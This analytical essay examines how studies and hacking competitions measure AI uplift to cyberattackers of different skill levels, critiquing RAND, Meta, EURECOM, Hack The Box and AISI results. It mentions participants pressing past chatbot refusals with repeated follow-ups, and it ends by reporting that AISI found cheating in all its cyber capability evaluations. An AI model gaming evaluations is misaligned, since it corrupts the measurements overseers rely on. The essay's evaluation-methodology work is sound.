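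The choice of whom to time matters if less skilled people are slower by different factors on different tasks. A constant factor would shift every difficulty by the same amount on the logarithmic scale, leaving the order and spacing of the tasks unchanged. Two other tasks in the study suggest that the factor varies. One expert solved Cyber-Gateway, a web task, in about six minutes and Nokia, a puzzle about encoded text messages, in an hour. Intermediate participants averaged 57 minutes on Cyber-Gateway and 100 minutes on Nokia. Nokia therefore took the expert about ten times as long as the web task, but took the intermediates less than twice as long. One expert can't establish a general rule, but experience plausibly speeds people up far more on a familiar kind of bug than on an odd puzzle.

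For people with little training, the larger problem is that they may never finish, as with the harder RAND challenges that Sperisen and colleagues describe. A researcher who knows that a specialist needs two hours still can't tell whether a novice would need ten hours, need a year of study first, or give up. The novice's chance of finishing depends on whether any step requires something they don't know and can't find out in time, which the specialist's total time doesn't show.

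### Two ways to spend four hours

A specialist can take equally long on two tasks for different reasons. Suppose the first requires checking 120 pages of a website for a simple flaw, at two minutes per page. The second involves a program that reads an obscure file format. The specialist spends three hours and fifty minutes working out how the format behaves, then ten minutes writing the exploit. Both tasks take four hours, so they would count as equally difficult if tiers were based on time.

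AI would affect the two tasks differently. A chatbot with knowledge of the file format might cut the second task to twenty minutes, but it won't save much time on the first if it can't operate the website. An agent that can work through the pages might finish the first task in minutes, but it may make little progress on the second if its model lacks knowledge of the format. AISI similarly cautions that AI performs poorly on some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily completes others that people find hard.

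The effect on a trial also depends on the participants. Many beginners would finish the first task without AI, because they could learn to check one page and then repeat the process, so AI would mainly make them faster. Few beginners would ever work out the file format without AI, so AI could determine whether they complete the second task. A trial that counted completions would then find large uplift on the second task and almost none on the first, although both are four-hour tasks.

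A task can be very quick for people who already have the relevant knowledge. At a competition that Petrov and Volkov organised with Hack The Box, the best human teams worked about as fast as the AI agents. Players attributed this to years of experience and to recognising the standard techniques that such challenges require. Their times are a poor guide to how long the task would take someone who had to discover those techniques, and a chatbot that explained them would have helped that person much more than it would have helped the best teams.

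In the novice study, expert solve times did not predict that one task would take a student with an AI agent seven times as long as another. Experts took a similar time on both tasks, about 37 minutes for CorpoFeed and an hour for Nokia. The student also solved Nokia in an hour, but CorpoFeed took her seven hours because the agent couldn't use the debugger properly and she had to do part of the work by hand. This is one person with one tool, and a newer agent might have had no trouble with the debugger.

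Trial designers can reduce this problem by recording what participants spend their hours on, such as searching for information, repetitive checking, or writing and fixing an exploit. Pairing each solve time with the skill level required, as AISI does, would also separate the two invented tasks, because the website check is apprentice-level work and the file format task probably isn't.

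## Controlled trials with novices and experts

Three controlled studies have compared people at different skill levels, with and without AI, on security tasks. RAND published one in 2026 and Meta published one in 2024. The third, also from 2026, covers reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). In all three, the less skilled group appeared to gain more from AI. AI may narrow the skill gap, but each study has a feature that could produce the same pattern even if it doesn't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cautions that uplift results are sensitive to who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt. It adds that people commonly rely on such studies without clearly understanding where the results stop applying.

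Most of the differences in RAND's and Meta's studies were also too small to distinguish from chance, which may mean only that no effect was visible at that tier.

### RAND's three attack chains

AISI commissioned RAND to study attackers below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues ran a trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. Participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Those with AI used chatbots based on leading models of the time: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

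| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in completion rate on the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of finishers with AI, compared with finishers without it | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

The completion gains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. RAND's published summary omits facts needed to interpret these results: the completion rates without AI, the number of people in each skill group, the steps in each chain, and how the researchers set the difficulty. It also doesn't compare the models or describe what the control group could use instead of AI.

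The floor effect on the harder chains hides any gain in ability, but the result still puts an upper bound on how many new attackers AI could have produced under these conditions. If two of the roughly 78 people with AI completed a hard chain, the true success rate for similar people would be unlikely to be above 9%. RAND's result therefore supports only the narrow claim that the chatbots of 2025 didn't get many non-experts through attacks this hard in eight hours. It doesn't show that the chatbots gave no help, and it doesn't apply to the AI agent that later solved the same challenges.

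### Eighteen points against five

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the novices' larger gain may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern seen in other studies, where AI helps weaker performers most. They describe the evidence as limited. Whether the figures show levelling depends on how many people in each group would have finished the easiest chain without AI.

The next table gives three invented sets of completion rates that all produce gains of 18 and 5 points. The last two columns show how much ability AI would have added to each group on the Rasch scale.

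| Novices, without and with AI | Technical participants, without and with AI | Ability added to novices | Ability added to technical participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 28% | 50% and 55% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 40% and 58% | 90% and 95% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 40% and 58% | 94% and 99% | 0.7 | 1.8 |

If the first row is right, AI did narrow the skill gap, because it raised the novices' ability about six times as much as the technical participants'. If the second is right, AI helped both groups equally, as in the earlier example, and the technical participants improved less only because nine in ten of them would have finished without it. If the third is right, AI helped the technical participants more.

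Sperisen and colleagues write that participants generally struggled even with AI, so an unaided rate of 90% or more seems unlikely. But they were describing the trial as a whole, and the easiest chain may have been an exception. Levelling is probably the better guess about which row is closest, though the published figures can't establish it.

Chance could also explain the gap. If RAND recruited equal numbers of novices and technical participants and everyone attempted the easiest chain, each combination of skill and AI access would have about 39 people. Even if AI raised both groups' completion rates by the same number of points, the measured gains would differ by 13 points or more by chance 27% to 36% of the time, depending on the row. A trial would need roughly 1,000 to 1,500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point difference.

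The finishing times weakly support levelling. Even if the technical participants were near a ceiling on completion, AI could still have made them much faster, but their speed-up was smaller than the novices'. As noted earlier, comparing only finishers can understate AI's benefit. That bias should be stronger among novices, whose completion rate apparently rose more, so it can't easily explain their larger speed-up. However, very few novices may have finished without AI. If only five did, one unusually slow person could account for much of the difference.

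### Onboarding uplift

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in the attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They contrast this with an "execution" boost, which would help equally with every task in the chain.

A shrinking gain along a chain of questions isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because fewer people reach the later questions, so success rates on them approach zero. In the following invented example, a novice without AI has a 40% chance of answering each question they reach. AI raises that chance to 55%, either on every question or only on the first.

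| Share of novices who answer the question | Without AI | AI helps on every question | AI helps only on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| Second question | 16% | 30% | 22% |
| Third question | 6% | 17% | 9% |
| Fourth question | 3% | 9% | 4% |

The gain shrinks whether AI helps only at the start or throughout the chain. It shrinks faster in the first case, but with 39 novices using AI, the two explanations' predictions for the third question differ by only about three people. RAND's finding is compatible both with onboarding uplift and with AI that helps throughout a chain that most novices can't get far into.

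Comparing only the people who reached a later question could understate how much AI helps there. If AI gets weaker novices past the first question, the AI group at the second question will contain more weak people than the control group does. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning some participants to start at a later stage, with the earlier steps already completed for them. They could also record when people give up, to help separate the effects of motivation and skill.

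Individual cases show that the mechanism is plausible. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a fairly new player at the Break The Syntax competition who met an unfamiliar restriction in a program-exploitation challenge. An AI assistant identified the type of restriction and suggested a general approach, but it didn't produce the flag. The paper argues that an occasional player would most likely have given up at that point without AI. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* similarly attributes part of its novice's progress to the "structured orientation" that an AI agent provided. Neither case has a control group, so they show how onboarding might happen but not how often it does.

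A pass-or-fail score would miss this kind of help, which may still matter over more than eight hours. A beginner who would have quit on the first day might keep learning for months. Aguirre and colleagues advise company security teams to prepare for attackers who persist longer because of AI, though their trial couldn't show whether such people would eventually complete an attack.

Half of the participants with AI had a chatbot refuse at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up attempts. The trial therefore measured what people gained from chatbots with safeguards in place, and an attacker with an unrestricted model might gain more.

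Refusals could have contributed to the onboarding pattern. A chatbot that explains how to scan a network but refuses to help with a break-in will help most at the start of an attack chain. When Wan and colleagues tested Llama 3 and comparable models in 2024, the models complied more often with requests about network reconnaissance than with requests about gaining higher privileges. Those were different models, and RAND's summary doesn't break down refusals by stage, so checking this possibility would require the full data.

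### Meta's experiment in 2024

Wan and colleagues avoided refusals by giving participants an unmoderated version of Llama 3 405B. The experiment's result is a poor guide to what current models could add, because Llama 3 failed every exploitation attempt when the same paper tested it as an autonomous attacker. The experiment is still a useful example of how a study's design can produce what looks like skill-levelling.

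The 62 volunteers were 31 offensive-security experts and 31 people with technical backgrounds. In the second hour, when they had the AI, they copied text between the chatbot and their own terminal. The table compares the two hours across the four phases described earlier, from scanning the target to gaining full control.

| Result | Less experienced group | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in phases completed in the AI hour | 22% more (39 instead of 32) | 6% fewer |
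| Average time saved on phases completed in both hours | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value for the difference in phase completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| People who felt they learned faster with the AI | 22 of 31 | 17 of 31 |
| People who reported less mental effort with the AI | 22 of 31 | 13 of 31 |

Both machines came from the hacking site Hack The Box, whose users had mostly placed them in the three easiest of its ten difficulty categories. They weren't easy for the 31 less experienced volunteers, who were technically trained Meta employees. Each volunteer had four phases to complete per hour, for a possible group total of 124. The group completed 32 in the first hour and 39 in the second, an average of slightly more than one phase per person each time, which is close to the minimum.

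The experts' position is less clear. One was pleased that the AI was "as bad as I am" at such machines, which suggests that at least some experts had room to improve. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment could detect only large effects, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit in either group. They also describe the uplift as "negligible", which is a stronger conclusion than the data support. It would be safer to say that no effect was visible at this tier, with this model, in an hour.

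### Why the second hour differed from the first

Everyone had an hour's practice before using the AI, so the volunteers already knew how to connect to the practice system and what the four phases involved. They had only five to ten minutes' break between machines. The less experienced group improved by seven phases in total. Practice alone could account for that if the first hour taught seven of the 31 people how to run a proper network scan.

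Practice might also explain why the two groups' results went in different directions. Someone who has never attacked a machine can learn a great deal in an hour, while a professional who does it every week learns little. Even with a useless AI, the less experienced group would then improve and the experts would stay roughly where they were, which is the same pattern that skill-levelling would produce.

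Other features of the second hour worked against the AI. Some volunteers may have felt rushed because earlier delays pushed the session into their scheduled meetings. At least one person, who would normally have interrupted the model's long answers, let them finish so the observers would have a complete record. An outage also forced seven of the 31 experts to do the AI hour on a later day. These problems could have hidden a real benefit, so it is unclear whether the measured differences are too large or too small.

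Using two machines caused less trouble because Wan and colleagues randomised the order of the machines, so a difference in difficulty would add noise without consistently favouring the AI. They could also have randomised the order of AI access, giving half the volunteers the AI in the first hour. This would have balanced practice across the two conditions, but people who had the AI first might then have applied what they learned from it in the second hour. RAND's separate groups avoid that problem but add variation, because they compare different people.

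The volunteers' impressions don't resolve the uncertainty. The less experienced group reported less mental effort with AI, and this was the only survey result that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked. But people's opinions of the AI were almost unrelated to how much time they saved with it, with correlations below 0.2, so someone may find a task more pleasant with AI without making more progress on it.

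### Reading compiled programs

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) used a more balanced design, in which 48 participants each analysed two programs, one with AI and one without. The researchers randomised both the order of the programs and which one came with AI, so practice shouldn't consistently favour either condition. EURECOM, the French research institute where one of the team works, presented the study in December 2025 under the heading "AI as an Equalizer".

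The participants read the programs in IDA Pro, a standard tool that converts machine code into something closer to source code, and explained in writing how someone could obtain the flag. They didn't carry out an attack, and they couldn't run the programs or use a debugger. This kind of reverse engineering is often necessary to exploit a program when its source code isn't available, so the study measures one component of a vulnerability task.

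Participants with AI access could ask a model to summarize functions, suggest better variable names, identify known algorithms, and point out possible vulnerabilities. They could also chat freely with it. The available models included GPT-4o, the default, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Twenty-four participants called themselves experts and averaged six years of reverse-engineering experience, while 24 called themselves novices and averaged two. Two years is enough to count as a technical participant under the stricter definition, and the researchers mainly recruited people who had already used AI for this work, so the study provides little information about people who have never seen compiled code.

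Two researchers scored each explanation out of 8, giving one point for each of seven checkpoints, such as recognising an encryption algorithm or spotting a flaw, and one for a fully correct solution. The main outcome was the "understanding rate", the score divided by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an improvement of about 98% before rounding (p = 0.03). Experts improved only marginally, and the difference wasn't significant.

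### Whether the two programs were equally hard

Basque and colleagues designed the two programs to match. One imitated a server with its own communication protocol, and the other imitated an encrypted file manager. Both had 26 functions and between 420 and 470 lines of code, and they had nearly identical scores on a standard measure of how difficult code is to read. Unaided participants' results on the two programs didn't differ significantly, and the researchers concluded that the programs were similarly difficult.

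The average scores, however, suggest that the file manager was harder than the server. Across all sessions, experts averaged 5.38 out of 8 on the server and 4.21 on the file manager, while novices averaged 3.79 and 2.46. A check with so few people could easily miss a real difference in difficulty.

Random assignment keeps the comparison fair if about half of each group had AI on each program. But with only 24 novices, the split could have been uneven by chance. If 15 of them had AI on the easier program and nine had it on the harder one, some of the apparent benefit of AI would come from the difference in difficulty between the programs.

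### Whether novices reached expert level

Basque and colleagues report that novices with AI understood programs at an expert rate, because they found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts. But a test for a difference cannot show that two groups are the same, as Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans vs. Machines*, a follow-up with several of the same researchers. They instead used a non-inferiority test, which requires choosing a margin, in their case one point of understanding, and checking whether the data rule out a larger shortfall.

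The original study has no such test for novices and experts. Its published rates are 0.07 for novices with AI and about 0.08 for experts, so the two groups may well have performed similarly. The evidence that AI helped novices is stronger than the evidence that it closed their gap with experts.

People can also get a higher understanding rate by stopping early. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes has a rate of 0.10, while someone who solves the whole task in 100 minutes has 0.08. The designers expected novices to need two hours per program and experts one, but both groups spent between 65 and 71 minutes on average, and novices stopped with much lower scores. So a higher rate doesn't mean that novices with AI could complete what experts completed. For a trial of attackers, the final score matters more, because attackers may not be able to exploit a program they only partly understand.

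The scoring also rewarded recognising standard algorithms, which AI does well. Participants could earn three of the eight points on the server, and two on the file manager, by naming such algorithms. When the AI renamed functions that implemented them, 85% of its names were accurate, compared with 66% of the names people chose. For the programs' other functions, the AI had no significant advantage. By identifying a well-known encryption routine, the AI can earn a novice a point that an expert would have earned without help.

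That help is real because identifying familiar code is part of the job. A program with mostly custom code would offer fewer chances to do this, so novices might gain less. In this case, the mix of familiar and custom code affects the result as much as the task's overall difficulty does.

### Whether experts had room to improve

A ceiling effect doesn't explain the experts' result. Basque and colleagues report that experts averaged 4.79 out of 8 without AI, which leaves more than 3 points to gain. That figure is probably mislabelled, because it matches the experts' average over all sessions, with and without AI. The novices' supposedly unaided score of 3.12 matches their overall average too. But an overall average of 4.79 still puts experts well below the maximum, and nothing prevented them from working faster.

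Even with AI, experts may not have been able to make all of that possible improvement. Participants lost points for anything they failed to mention, so an expert who understood an algorithm but didn't name it could get a score that understated their understanding. AI wouldn't necessarily improve a brief explanation by someone who already knew the answer.

Experts also used the AI nearly as much as novices did, so their small gain wasn't simply a result of ignoring the tool. In their conference slides, Basque and colleagues count 728 queries from experts and 789 from novices, or about 30 and 33 per person.

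With AI, experts were more than twice as fast on four functions that implemented standard algorithms, but they took more than three times as long on two functions with custom logic. Basque and colleagues think experts moved their effort from routine code to unfamiliar code, with little net change in the understanding rate. If so, it would be wrong to say that AI had no effect on experts' work, even if the average change were exactly zero.

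Three participants followed an incorrect AI suggestion that the server contained a memory error, and they spent more than twice the usual time on the functions concerned. Participants who used the vulnerability-finding feature more tended to score lower, although they may have turned to it because they were already stuck.

EURECOM's account makes misunderstandings caused by AI sound more common than the paper does. According to that account, AI suggestions led to false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions. In the paper, 20 of the 96 written explanations contained a misunderstanding, but half of those came from sessions without AI, and the researchers traced only the three invented memory errors to the AI.

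The study gives better evidence about experts than Meta's does, because it balanced the order of the sessions and left visible room for improvement, but it still can't rule out a useful gain. Comparing 24 sessions with AI to 24 without gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. Analysing each person's two sessions as a pair might have been more sensitive, but Basque and colleagues used tests for independent groups. Their result is better evidence for "little net benefit to experts on these programs, with these models" than for "no benefit".

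EURECOM compares the experts with the experienced programmers in a METR trial, who were 19% slower when they could use AI tools from early 2025. It attributes both results to time spent checking and correcting AI output. The comparison makes that explanation more plausible, but the programmers slowed down, while the reverse engineers' average rate rose slightly. In the follow-up by Doria and colleagues, three newer AI agents working alone came within the one-point margin of the best human participants on both programs. Experts who repeated the study with those agents would have much less to correct, so the original result may not hold for them.

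## Hacking competitions with and without AI

The two trials that included experts had only 31 and 24 experts, too few to detect a modest gain reliably. Competitions attract many more skilled people and set many more tasks. NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event that Hack The Box held in November 2025, may provide the largest comparison so far. Human-only teams and teams with AI agents attempted the same 36 challenges, which covered nine domains and four levels of difficulty.

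### NeuroGrid's results

Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares the 958 human-only and 120 AI-assisted teams that attempted at least one challenge. For each challenge, it divides the AI-assisted teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate, then averages these ratios by difficulty. The average was 2.40 for very easy challenges, 3.89 for medium ones and 2.97 for hard ones. Hack The Box concludes that AI helps most at medium difficulty and advises companies to give AI to mid-career staff first.

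The advantage also shrank towards the top of the rankings, from 3.2 across all teams to 2.84 in the top quarter, 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

"AI-assisted" is a loose description, because the agents seem to have done most of the work. 0ca, who developed the fifth-place agent, explains in *Neurogrid CTF* (2025) that the human mainly started the agent, noticed when it stopped, and prompted it to try something else. NeuroGrid is therefore better evidence about supervised agents than about a beginner who asks a chatbot for help.

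### The claimed peak at medium difficulty

The ratio of the AI teams' solve rate to the human teams' can't exceed 1 divided by the human rate, because the AI teams can't solve more than 100% of the challenges. Human teams solved 19.1% of the very easy challenges, which limited the ratio to about 5. They solved 5.9% of the easy challenges, which raised the limit to about 17. The ratio therefore tends to make AI look more helpful at harder levels, even if it helps equally at every level.

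Comparing solve rates in percentage points and odds would be a useful check, but Hack The Box gives rates only for the two easiest levels. The combined rate for the medium and hard levels can be estimated from the overall averages. Teams that solved at least one challenge solved an average of 27% with AI and 16% without it. Including the teams that solved nothing (33 of the 120 AI teams and 517 of the 958 human teams) lowers these averages to 19.6% and 7.4%. 0ca lists nine very easy and nine easy challenges, which make up half the total, so the average solve rates for the medium and hard half must be about 8% with AI and 2% without it.

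| Level | Human-only | AI-assisted | Gain in percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 19.1% | 42.6% | 23.5 | 3.1 |
| Easy | 5.9% | 20.1% | 14.2 | 4.0 |
| Medium and hard together (estimate) | about 2% | about 8% | about 6 | about 4 |

In percentage points, the gap between the groups was largest on the very easy challenges and shrank as difficulty increased. Odds ratios varied less with difficulty. When success is rare, the odds ratio is only slightly larger than the ratio of solve rates, so it would be about 4.2 for medium challenges and 3.1 for hard ones. The odds ratios for easy and medium challenges are then almost the same, as are those for very easy and hard ones. On the Rasch scale, the AI teams' advantage was nearly constant, at between 1.1 and 1.4 units at every level.

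The fall on hard challenges depends on very few teams. No AI team solved three of the challenges, and each presumably counted as a ratio of zero in the average. According to 0ca, one was medium and two were hard, and the top human team solved all three. If only one of the 958 human teams solved a particular one of those hard challenges, a single solve among the 120 AI teams would have raised its ratio from zero to 8. The average across the nine hard challenges would then have risen from 2.97 to about 3.9, level with the medium challenges.

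Some AI teams may also have put fewer resources into the hard challenges. 0ca didn't expect language models to solve them and was trying to save money, so the agent ran on a free model first. 0ca tried OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.1 only on the last day, and it solved two hard and two medium challenges that were still open. A bigger budget might have changed the result on the hard challenges, where AI's advantage seemed to fall.

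Other data don't support a peak at middle difficulty either. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) compares solve times before and after language models became available and finds reductions at all four difficulty levels, from 27% at "Hard" to 67% at "Insane". This before-and-after comparison has its own problems, and it measures speed rather than success, but the largest reduction was at the hardest level.

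### Why the advantage shrank among the best teams

The limit on ratios also affects the decline from 3.2 to 1.69. If the top 5% of human teams solved half of the challenges, a ratio of 1.69 would mean that the top AI teams solved about 85%. That is an odds ratio of 5.5, compared with about 3 for all teams. If the top human teams solved only a fifth, the odds ratio would be 2. The AI teams' advantage may therefore be larger or smaller among the best teams than among all teams, and Hack The Box doesn't publish the solve rates needed to determine which.

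The top 5% of AI teams is only six teams, compared with 48 human teams. Comparing the best team from each group gives even weaker evidence, because there were eight times as many human teams, so they were more likely to include an exceptional one.

*picoCTF*, a student competition run by Carnegie Mellon University, shows how a high starting solve rate limits the gain that can be measured. It attracted 14,286 participants in 2026. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams ranked 6th to 50th solved 81% of the hard challenges in 2025 and 100% in 2026. Across the whole field, the solve rate on hard challenges rose from between 5% and 7% in earlier years to more than 18%. The field's rate roughly tripled, while the strong teams' rate rose by a factor of only 1.23, the largest increase possible from 81%. These figures are therefore not enough to conclude that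 weaker teams gained more.

Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most plausible main cause of the change, although the platform doesn't record who used it. The hard tier no longer separated the strong teams from one another, but it was more informative about the field as a whole than before, because fewer teams got the lowest score.

NeuroGrid's speed results are also hard to interpret. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 1.4 times as fast overall and 4.1 times as fast in the top 5%, based on the median time of the teams that solved each challenge. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says AI teams were marginally slower on average, and a Hack The Box press release says lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower. These figures may use different averages and cover different groups of teams. Leaving out failures can also make AI look slow, as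 noted earlier.

### Who chose to use AI

Nobody assigned teams to use AI or go without it in NeuroGrid, which Hack The Box calls a "controlled comparison". Entrants to the AI event had to connect an agent to the competition platform, so many were probably experienced developers who had built or adapted one. The human event was easier to enter on a whim, and 54% of its active teams solved nothing.

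Differences in effort could account for much of the gap on the very easy challenges. A team that tried one challenge and left still counts as failing the other 35, whereas an agent can work through the whole list without getting bored. If 55% of the human teams made only a token attempt, and the rest solved very easy challenges as often as the AI teams did, the human solve rate would be 19%, which matches Hack The Box's result. But the same assumption predicts a human solve rate of about 9% on the easy challenges, and the actual rate was 5.9%, so effort probably isn't the whole explanation.

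Leaving out the teams that solved nothing reduces the advantage to 27% against 16%, a ratio of 1.7. This comparison is also imperfect, because AI may be the reason some teams solved their first challenge. Hack The Box doesn't describe any check that the human-only teams worked without AI, and any secret use would make the gap look smaller.

A later competition suggests that strong teams are more likely to adopt AI. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for companies, 54 teams had registered accounts for AI agents. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, the company's brief on the contest, reports that these included 17 of the top 25 teams but only 33 of the top 100. The agent accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags, although people submitting from their own accounts may also have used chatbots. If the best teams adopt agents first, teams with agents will rank higher than other teams even when the agents contribute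 little. The brief says that the association between having agents and ranking higher doesn't prove that agents improved performance.

Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, and its report on NeuroGrid recommends training for every group of staff it discusses. This doesn't make the solve rates wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with the career advice, since the report sorts teams by rank and challenges by difficulty and has no data on career stage.

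### Experts and novices with the same assistant

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of William & Mary and IBM Research, reports how people divided the work with an AI assistant during a 24-hour university competition. NeuroGrid's results don't show how its participants divided the work with their agents. Of the 95 competitors at the university event, 41 took part in the study and got access to an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude models. Nine of the 17 new challenges were easy, six were medium and two were hard.

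The researchers classed only three of the 41 participants as experts, based on their self-rated hacking knowledge, and 17 had never entered a hacking competition. The "experts" were therefore mostly capable students rather than working specialists.

Before the event, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". High- and low-scoring teams differed mainly in when they did this. High-scoring teams tended to hand over whole challenges early, which may have earned them the easy points quickly, and later broke the remaining problems into smaller parts. Low-scoring teams began with specific questions and handed over more as time passed or the challenges got harder.

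On difficult challenges, players with little hacking knowledge got stuck in what the researchers call "rabbit holes". They gave the AI assistant too little information, received a plausible but wrong approach, and kept refining it. More knowledgeable players told the assistant what they suspected and which results looked odd, and this helped it change direction.

Tang and colleagues asked the challenges' author to review a few of the conversations in detail. In the hardest case, which involved firmware from an unknown device, one team added its own knowledge and solved the first part, getting further than any of the AI agents the researchers had run alone on that challenge. Another team added little and made no progress. On a simpler programming challenge, the first team gave no such help and did no better than the agents. These are selected examples, but they suggest that human expertise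 matters most on tasks the AI can't finish alone.

Some novices did well by asking for explanations instead of answers. One participant with no experience in any of the competition's subjects solved several challenges this way and came second among those with no experience. The participant believed several of these would have been impossible without the assistant. Other novices repeatedly resubmitted the same challenge, hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues say this worked only 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' tasks in general, but their appendix defines the 13% as the share that ended in failure, so it is unclear whether resubmitting was a bad strategy.

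The study also reports that skill with AI partly made up for a lack of hacking knowledge. Among participants with little hacking knowledge but high AI expertise, 64% scored intermediate or high. But the researchers measured AI expertise by the number of security challenges people said they had already solved with AI. Someone who has solved ten challenges that way has practised hacking as well as prompting, so the result doesn't separate the two skills.

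The study also can't estimate uplift, because it had no comparison group without AI and didn't compare the participants' scores with those of the other 54 competitors. Its evidence that human guidance helps an agent also lacks a comparison. The developers of the best agent returned to the five challenges it had failed and solved two of them by giving it hints and fixing its tools. Some of that improvement could be luck, because they didn't rerun the agent on those challenges without human help.

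Even with AI assistance, some types of challenge still seem to be harder than others. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition in which every team used AI. The 17 teams that worked with a model step by step solved an average of 38% of the cryptography challenges, 29% of the web challenges and 5% of those that involved exploiting compiled programs. Three of the five challenges in that last category went unsolved, even by the five teams that relied wholly or partly on autonomous agents. These rates overstate how well teams did overall, because the analysis includes only the 22 of 38 teams with at least one valid solve.

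Competition records are most useful to trial designers before recruitment starts. They cover many tasks at several levels and include experts whom few trials could afford, so designers can use them to see which challenges leave strong players room to improve. Designers can't tell from these records how much AI improved anyone's performance. An organiser could measure this by randomly assigning willing teams to use AI on half of the challenges at each level and work without it on the rest, if someone could enforce the rule.

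## What AI systems solve alone at each tier

At NeuroGrid, the people on an AI-assisted team seem to have done little more than keep their agent running. Participants in an uplift trial could likewise hand the whole task to an agent and wait for the flag. Researchers can estimate how well these participants would do by running the AI alone. They can also repeat these runs whenever a new model comes out, whereas a human trial like RAND's takes months.

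### RAND's challenges after the trial

Almost none of the participants in RAND's trial completed the harder attack chains, but in the later retest on the same tasks, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour. Sperisen and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that anyone who could install Claude Code could now solve the challenges.

The retest used newer models and also ran them as agents. With a chatbot, a beginner still has to type the commands, notice which part of an error message matters, and decide what to tell the chatbot next. An agent does all of that, so the 2025 models might also have solved some of the chains if they had been run as agents. RAND could test this by running them as agents on the same challenges, which would probably cost little. Testing novices with the 2026 models as chatbots would require another human trial.

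AISI's tests better isolate the effect of changing the model, because AISI compares models using simple agent software and a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text) per task. AISI estimates that under these conditions Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. A change of model can therefore greatly increase what AI solves alone at a given tier in under a year. But Mythos Preview is stronger than the models in RAND's retest, so AISI's figures don't show how much of RAND's result came from the models and how much came from using them as agents.

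Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on progress another model had left on the target, which saved time and money. A second run on the same machine may therefore be easier than the first unless someone restores the machine in between.

### How the tiers moved

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (early 2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges. Experts had sorted the challenges into four tiers by judging the skill an attacker would need and comparing them with public challenges.

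| Tier | What a task requires | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following basic instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting a common vulnerability in a new context | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining exploits | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Several insights and non-trivial programming | 1 of 12 |

The solve rate falls from tier to tier, but the difference between medium and hard could easily be due to chance. If the model had the same 12.5% chance of solving every task in both tiers, the probability that it would solve at most one of the twelve hard tasks would be more than half. The model succeeded at 40% of the tests of operational security, such as avoiding detection, but only 6.25% of the tests of vulnerability exploitation. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the operational security tasks depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands.

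In a Hack The Box competition in April 2025, autonomous AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy-tier challenges, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). They matched the 403 human teams on the simple, one-step problems but did far worse on the final multi-step ones. DeepMind's model solved half of its easy tasks at around the same time. Differences in tasks, models, agent software and limits on effort could all explain the gap, so the shared "easy" label is no basis for comparing the results.

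AISI's results are better for following change over time because AISI keeps the same four skill levels. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5, which AISI tested later, scored 71.4% at expert level, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 scored 99% at practitioner level. All the leading models have fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026.

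Part of the change since early 2025 comes from letting models do more work on each task. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed 30 commands per challenge, while AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens on its harder tasks. AISI has found that raising such limits changes which tasks agents can solve, so an AI solve rate means little without the limit. In July 2026, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model obtained a flag before counting it as a success.

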